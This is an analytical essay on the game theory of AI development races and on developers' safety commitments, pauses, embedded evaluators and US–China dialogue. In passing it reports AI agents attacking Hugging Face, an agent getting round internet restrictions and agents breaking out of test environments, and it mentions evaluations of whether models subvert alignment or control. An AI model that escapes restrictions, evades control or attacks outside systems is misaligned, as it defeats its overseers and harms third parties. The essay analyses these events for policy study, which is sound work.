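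Differences between finished models suggest that later training matters a lot. In Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude Opus 4.5 chose the cooperative action 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent. The developers don't publish their full training data, but both models probably learned from much of the same public writing. If models do learn zero-sum attitudes from that writing, later training can apparently suppress or strengthen them.

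No published experiment appears to have changed the amount of scarcity or zero-sum content in a model's training text and then measured cooperation. The hypothesis is therefore plausible but untested. To test it, researchers could continue the pretraining of one base model on four sets of short stories about people:

| | One side's gain is the other's loss | Both sides can gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Shortage** | Two villages fight over the last well | Two villages dig a new well together |
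| **Plenty** | Two rich merchants compete for one title | Two rich merchants open a shared port |

The sets would match in length and style. They would leave out AI and game theory so that the models could not memorise answers to the test. A fifth copy would train on unrelated text. The researchers would then give all five copies the same later training and test them before and after it. The likely cause of a fall in cooperation would be rivalry if it followed both sets of zero-sum stories, or scarcity itself if it followed both sets about shortage.

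The tests should separate a mistaken belief that the situation is zero-sum from a wish to win. To test for the belief, researchers could describe the database without giving payoffs and ask whether both companies can gain. They could then offer the model a choice between 2 units for each side and 1.5 for itself with nothing for the other. A selfish agent would take the 2 units, so an agent that chooses 1.5 is giving up half a unit to be ahead. In the earlier notation, its weight *w* on the other's payoff is below −1/4.

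The researchers would need several training runs for each set of stories, because two runs on the same text can produce models that behave differently. Detecting a fall in cooperation from 50 to 40 per cent takes nearly 400 independent choices per group, and thousands of answers from one model would not count as independent evidence about the effect of its training text. Repeated runs are affordable with small models but much less so with the largest ones.

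## Why AI developers race

AI developers choose how long to test a model before releasing it, and a company that tests for longer may lose customers to one that tests less. With the same payoffs as in the travel agents' example, this is also a prisoner's dilemma, and hurrying is the dominant action.

These payoffs leave out accidents. After a serious failure at one company, the whole industry could lose customers and face strict new laws. Suppose such failures reduce each company's payoff by an average of *d* whenever at least one company hurries.

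| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 2, 2 | −*d*, 3 − *d* |
| **A hurries** | 3 − *d*, −*d* | 1 − *d*, 1 − *d* |

If B is careful, A does better by being careful too once *d* exceeds 1. If B hurries, A gets 1 more by hurrying as well, however large *d* is, because A bears the accident cost either way. A *d* above 1 therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. A should be careful if it puts the chance that B will be careful above 1/*d*, which is one half at *d* = 2 and one quarter at *d* = 4. A large enough fine would still make both companies careful, but they no longer need one if each has good reason to believe the other will be careful. When *d* is below 1, A does better by hurrying even if it is certain that B will be careful.

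The game is a stag hunt because a second hurried company adds nothing to the danger. If each hurried release reduced both companies' payoffs by a further *d*, and *d* were greater than 1, each company would do better to take care whatever the other did. The table fits a single disaster that ruins everyone better than it fits many small failures that add up.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) found a similar pattern in a more detailed model. Two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety research, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can occur. When the risk of disaster is low, constant racing is an equilibrium but permanent joint restraint is not. The reverse is true when the risk is high, and at intermediate risk both are equilibria.

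The size of that middle range depends on how much business the firms take from each other. Suppose progress raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half the firms' top speed. Firms that slow down together each give up 0.5 in profit growth, while a firm that slows down alone gives up 1. Joint restraint can therefore last once the rate of disasters reaches about 0.5, but racing remains an equilibrium until the rate exceeds 1. If progress did less damage to the rival's profit, the two limits would be closer.

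People also tend to rush when a rival rushes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people raced in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Players were no more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice nearly doubled if their rival had made one in the previous round.

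The evidence for the effect named in the title is weaker. The effect of falling behind was barely statistically significant in one of the full analyses and not significant in the other, and the researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

### The race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race that ends when one team builds a transformative AI. It works as follows:

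1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1.
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.
5. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds.

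The number *e* is *enmity*, the loss a team feels when someone else wins. Suppose no team knows any capability, even its own. In equilibrium all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than another team's win. But it also makes the wins it would have had anyway riskier, which costs it ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance at

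*s* = μ/(*en*),

or at full safety if this is above 1. The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No capabilities** | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| **Their own** | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| **Everyone's** | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

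The model represents a zero-sum outlook through enmity, *e*, which measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, so it has no reason to take risks. At *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A race between two teams becomes strictly zero-sum only at *e* = 2, where success gives the winner 1 and the other team −1. Armstrong and colleagues did not analyse values of *e* above 1.

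The same number represents lost profits, fear of what a rival would do with the technology, and the wish to win. A mistaken belief that a rival's success would be ruinous therefore increases the danger as much as a correct one.

Some models assume rivalry. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives each country a payoff equal to its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, and concludes that both will cut safety to the minimum. But this payoff includes no cost for accidents, so a country would cut safety even without rivalry (ψ = 0).

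*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models both safety and rivalry, and argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. A country that loses the race without a disaster gets a payoff of 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and works much like enmity. Cutting safety makes a country faster, but this helps less when technological uncertainty is high. Racing is then a bad choice unless *W* is large.

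### Numbers of teams and what they know

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. But more teams can make the race safer when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams then take the most risks and are less likely to win against many rivals. At μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and about 1 per cent with five.

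The race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts safety when the runner-up is close behind. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its safety below the leader's level by the full capability gap between them. The leader therefore lowers its own safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the runner-up.

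This does not justify secrecy in general, because teams in the model choose their safety level only once and cannot respond to what others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, and hidden progress makes restraint harder. A firm whose new capabilities stay secret until release can build a lead before its rival notices. When the risk is in the middle range, restraint may then last only if the delay before the rival notices is short enough. Knowing a rival's strength can tempt a leader to take risks, but seeing what a rival does lets a firm respond to cheating.

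### Five conditions for cooperation

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identified five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety. Recent events show how each can help or hinder that cooperation.

- *Trust* is a company's confidence that others will be careful too. According to the blog Interconnected, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei refused to hold hands for a photograph at the India AI Impact Summit. That is a small sign of low trust, and Altman later supported Amodei's call to slow down.
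- *Shared upside* is what companies gain if all are careful. Interconnected also describes rural residents opposing new data centres. The whole industry needs such sites, so developers might all benefit if a good safety record made the public more welcoming.
- *Low exposure* means that a company loses little by being careful alone. US limits on chip exports slow Chinese developers, which makes it less risky for American ones to take their time. The same limits may reduce trust between the two countries.
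- *Low advantage* means that a company gains little by hurrying alone. Developers' internal models can be well ahead of their public ones, so this condition is hard to meet at present.
- *Shared downside* is what companies lose if all hurry. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and because that company hosts other developers' models, such failures can harm competitors as well.

A higher accident cost *d* makes hurrying alone less attractive and hurrying together worse, but it also increases the exposure of a company that is careful alone. A large *d* therefore makes care possible without making it the dominant action.

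Askell and colleagues assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, though they acknowledge that latecomers sometimes do better because they can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. Drug companies also gain from speed, yet they don't reduce safety to a bare minimum. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, legal liability and market pressure make unsafe products expensive for the company that sells them.

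### Sharing the winner's gains

Askell and colleagues also mention agreements to share the economic gains from winning, which would lower both exposure and the advantage of hurrying. Suppose two teams with *e* = 1 agree that the winner will give the loser a third of its gain. The winner keeps two thirds, so losing is worth half as much as winning, as it is when *e* = 0.5. In the table above, the chance of disaster falls from 50 per cent to zero if neither team knows either team's capability, and from 67 to 42 per cent if both teams know both.

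Sharing money can't remove enmity that comes from fear of how a rival would use its AI. The winner would also have to pay after winning, when it might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the agreement. Sharing is therefore more promising for commercial races that continue from one model to the next than for a single race with an all-powerful winner.

### Does talk of a race create one?

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of an AI race and of talking about AI as a race, including cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. They accepted, however, that such talk partly reflected real changes in strategy.

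The careful-or-hurried game shows when talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. At *d* = 2, A is careful if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful. If race talk lowers A's estimate from 60% to 40%, A hurries, which gives B a reason to hurry too and seems to confirm the talk. If *d* is below 1, both companies hurry whatever they expect, so talk can't start a race in this way. It could still increase hostility or help to defeat rules that would have discouraged hurrying.

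There is good evidence that people use talk of a race to argue for speed and against rules. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a campaign website, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which warned that a Californian bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's comments on the US government's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times. Lawfare quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth as saying that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

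Transformer also argues that the story misrepresents China, whose main AI strategy focuses on spreading applications through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. But some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, and China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring ways to develop it.

Evidence that the talk changes what developers do is much weaker. Transformer reports a single anecdote, in which a Chinese participant at a conference in Shanghai said the US plan's language about a race made it harder to argue for safety measures in China. The article also draws on a forthcoming paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it isn't independent support for his earlier warning.

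Others reply that the rivalry is real and would exist whatever people called it. The historian Ferguson (2026) sees two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers, limited only by money and physics. An opinion article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Suppose a rival is about to launch an AI with an even chance of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, launching first at the same risk is worth 0.5, while letting the rival launch is worth 0.5(1 − *e*), where *e* is enmity, so any enmity at all makes launching first the better choice.

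This reply explains why a race is hard to stop, but not why it had to begin. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that the usual case for racing assumes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side should race whatever the other does. It disputes the assumed payoffs, arguing that people may overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

The disagreement is therefore partly about the size of *d*. Critics of race language are probably overestimating its effect if accidents would do developers little harm, but if the harm would be severe, expectations matter and careless talk could be damaging. Even then, changing the language may achieve little on its own, since friendly and competitive names had mixed effects in experiments on people. American developers would also compete with each other for customers even if nobody mentioned China.

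### Culture inside a company

A company whose leaders and staff care about the public would count harm to outsiders as well as its own losses, and so act on a larger *d*. If this raised *d* from 0.8 to 1.6, the company would no longer always hurry. It would be careful whenever it thought its rival was more than 62.5 per cent likely to be careful, but would still hurry if it expected the rival to hurry. A good culture could therefore help to start cooperation, but not protect that cooperation from a rival with a different culture.

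The evidence that culture has such effects in AI companies is thin. Askell and colleagues point out that employees of technology companies have shown they care about the social effects of their work. They also warn that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can make them behave that way. Neither point shows how much culture changes a company's decisions.

Concern about risk may have mixed effects, as one well-known case suggests. According to Transformer, researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace left to found Anthropic. The company now asks others to slow down, but its founding also added a competitor, which usually increases the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han is also ambiguous. Players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices, but those who began with an unsafe choice tended to make more of them later, which may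 reflect a lasting habit. Individual players are also a poor substitute for companies with boards and investors.

Tracing a developer's culture in its models is even harder. The wide gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast in the high-stakes stories described earlier could just as easily come from their developers' commercial aims or technical choices as from how people in the two companies treat each other. To separate these causes, researchers would need records of who made the training decisions and why, and developers rarely publish such records.

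## Commitments between AI developers

If accidents would harm developers enough, each company is willing to be careful as long as it expects its rivals to be. Since 2018, developers have made public promises that could create this expectation. How far a rival can rely on a promise depends on whether it is conditional on what others do, whether outsiders could tell if it was broken, what the developer would lose by breaking it, and who is not bound by it.

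### Stepping aside, sharing and pausing

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

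In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a promise like this lowers enmity, because a company that helps the winner loses less when someone else wins. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close enough and safe enough, so outsiders could hardly prove a breach. The charter sets no penalty for a breach and binds no other company. If Anthropic had made the same promise, and both came close at once, each might have had to stop and help the other.

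In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI later cited the clause as one way it had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. According to Euronews (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 leave out the promise. The charter was still on its website in June.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, requires less of its members. They use it to share safety research and good practice, which can help each of them without slowing any of them down. A rival therefore can't infer much from a company's membership about whether that company would delay a release.

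In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models. Each switched off some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users sought help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but less good at resisting attempts to get round their safeguards.

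The exchange was reciprocal, and both companies published their results, so anyone could see that each had done its part. But neither had to repeat it, and no other developers joined. It also covered only models already public, so neither company could tell from it whether its rival was rushing the next one.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic had also pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

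The old pledge could have made Anthropic a lone cooperator, pausing while others caught up. The new condition protects it from that. But if every developer followed the same rule, two companies that were level would never pause, because neither would have a significant lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that knows its rivals' strength cuts safety most in close races like this.

### Calls to slow down

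In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. According to AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The letter argues that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories had no power to commit their employers to using such tools.

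Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his view that "even an extra year or two", if companies used it to improve alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps:

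1. Each leading developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI within hours. Neither promise was conditional on the other, so both were unilateral, and neither company had agreed to a slower pace. Elon Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India reported that he thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary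 and pointing to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns.

### What happened to the evaluators

Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

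Evaluators' right to publish was contentious. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it has removed anything major.

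On 16 November, OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months inside OpenAI examining whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

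The access is narrower than Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who runs a safety research group, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees OpenAI hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

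Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. The evidence supports this conclusion. Critics could show the shortfall because Altman had specifically promised "employee-like access" and Apollo Research had secured the right to publicly explain the limits of its work.

Employees can also reveal a breach, if they feel safe doing so. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

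### The pauses

Both companies also stopped some work on their own. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and, according to its *Path to Astra*, held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. After an agent got round internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved a model due for release in October. Anthropic said in August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

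A pause costs money, so it is better evidence of caution than an essay. But both companies had just seen their agents break out of test environments, and either might have paused to repair its systems even if it didn't care about a race. The pauses therefore don't show that either company would wait for a rival's safety work, or pause if its own systems seemed under control.

Each company also decided alone when to restart, and outsiders had no independent way to check. It is unclear whether OpenAI's September pause has ended, but METR's planned assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run suggests that large-scale training has resumed or soon will.

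### Agreements involving governments

The six companies that signed the White House accord on 29 September pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its four assessors are part of how it is fulfilling that pledge. The accord is wider than the September promises because it includes Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI, but it is voluntary and doesn't require signatories to slow down.

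China's commerce ministry said that the United States and China held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and planned another exchange no later than November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements.

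US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He also said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The presidents met and discussed AI, but it is unclear whether officials held the planned exchange.

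Afterwards, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that AI should never take major military action on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. Without an agreed text, neither country can easily show that the other has broken the commitment.

The table compares the main promises.

| Promise | Does it depend on others? | Could outsiders see a breach? | Who is not bound? |
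|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's charter** | Yes, on a safe rival nearing AGI | Hardly, because OpenAI judges the rival | Every other developer |
| **Anthropic's scaling policy 3.0** | Yes, on Anthropic's lead | Partly, from its own reports | Every other developer |
| **Embedded evaluators** | No | Yes, if evaluators can publish | All but Anthropic and OpenAI |
| **Pauses** | No | Only with inside access | Every other developer |
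| **White House accord** | No | They can see whether a company names an auditor, but not what the auditor sees | Companies that didn't sign, including China's |
| **US–China dialogue** | Yes, on both governments taking part | They can see whether meetings happen, but not whether a government hides an incident | Other countries, and developers themselves |

None of these promises has a stated penalty, so a developer that breaks one mainly loses trust. California does require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation. But those fines are small for companies with billions in revenue, and a developer may rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy.

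### Verification

A rival can respond to a breach only once it learns of it. Suppose two developers with the standing payoffs are careful each month until one discovers that the other has hurried, after which both hurry for good. If a breach stays hidden for *k* months, the company that hurries earns 3 in each of those months and 1 in every later month. With continuation probability δ, staying careful is at least as good if

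δ<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1/2.

At δ = 0.9 a month, care is sustainable with a delay of six months (0.9⁶ = 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ = 0.48). Quarterly reports from evaluators could therefore support restraint that a yearly audit could not. These reports would have to reach rivals or a regulator, so it matters who controls publication.

An evaluator inside the company could check whether a training run is taking place, how large it is and whether the promised tests came first. In October, METR proposed that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have similar access to code and infrastructure as an employee. The evaluator could protect the company's trade secrets, because rivals would need to know only whether the company had kept its promise. Companies still worry that evaluators will take secrets to competitors. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators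 at work and barring evaluators from working for two developers at once. The second rule would make it harder for one team to compare rivals by the same standard.

Evaluators also have limited capacity. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers said the agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the researchers also acknowledge the agents' poorer judgement in their own report.

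Even with more time, evaluators can check that a company followed a procedure more reliably than they can tell whether its model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that test results are hard to apply beyond the test settings. This is a problem for the AI Futures Project's version of pacing, which would control when developers build systems above a given level of capability and so requires someone to measure capability first. A cap on the computing power used in training, or a fixed period of testing, would be easier to check, though a cap would not cover gains from better methods.

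### A law for every developer

One large developer outside an agreement can undo it, because the best response to a rival that hurries is to hurry too. Amodei accepts this, and in his September essay he calls regulation of all leading US developers the most effective way to slow down, because it would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for such legislation and listed what Anthropic had done voluntarily to follow them. Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* explains that Amodei means the principles as a minimum and that he opposes a federal law that would broadly override state rules.

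As with payments under a contract, the fine for a breach would have to be higher if evaluators missed more of them.

### Competition law

A private agreement to slow down could break antitrust law because it resembles the two sellers' agreement to keep prices high. In the United States, the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation.

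Good intentions may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price for contracts, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and an industry may not decide otherwise.

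According to Holland & Knight, existing exemptions give only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act treats joint research more leniently. It would fit a shared project on safety tests better than a promise by each company to limit its own research.

The promises that work best in theory are therefore the most likely to breach competition law. A promise such as "We will slow down if you do" can sustain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but it is also the clearest evidence of an agreement. Separate promises to admit evaluators are legally safer, but they give a company less assurance that its rivals will slow down too. A government could resolve this by ordering all developers to meet the same standard or by passing a specific exemption. Either would also let someone other than the companies weigh the harm to customers from slower progress against the benefit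 of fewer accidents.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics argue that the promises are cheap talk, meaning that developers give up nothing by making them and are not bound by them. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a target valuation of $2 trillion. One analyst quoted in the article said that investors were being asked to pay for safety credibility.

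However, a company can profit from a promise and still keep it. Amodei argues that competition can reward responsible practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this works but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which pushes others to race. Cheap talk can also help if accidents are harmful enough to make the game a stag hunt. Otherwise, the sceptics are right that promises alone achieve nothing.

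Others think a slowdown would protect the companies that are already ahead. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only large, established developers could afford the rules, and that METR has a funder with personal ties to Anthropic's leadership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, also points out that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow. He agrees that commercial racing makes harm more likely, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Legislators could address much of the concern about newcomers by applying the rules only to the most capable models, though this would still make it harder for a newcomer to catch up. It also wouldn't make the evaluators independent, which would require someone other than the developers to choose and pay them.

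The third objection is that rivals abroad won't slow down. Donald Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

In reply, Amodei proposes slowing down while keeping the lead, by restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting models from theft. These limits reduce the risk to American companies, but they give China reason to believe Global Times. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US government moved to stop Chinese companies from using AI chips remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new chip curbs to test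 the improved relations.

American developers could still slow down without waiting for China, but only by as much as their lead allows. For a longer slowdown, Chinese developers would have to accept limits too, and each country would need a way to check the other's training runs. The dialogue hasn't yet produced either, although shared testing methods and a working channel for incidents would be a start.
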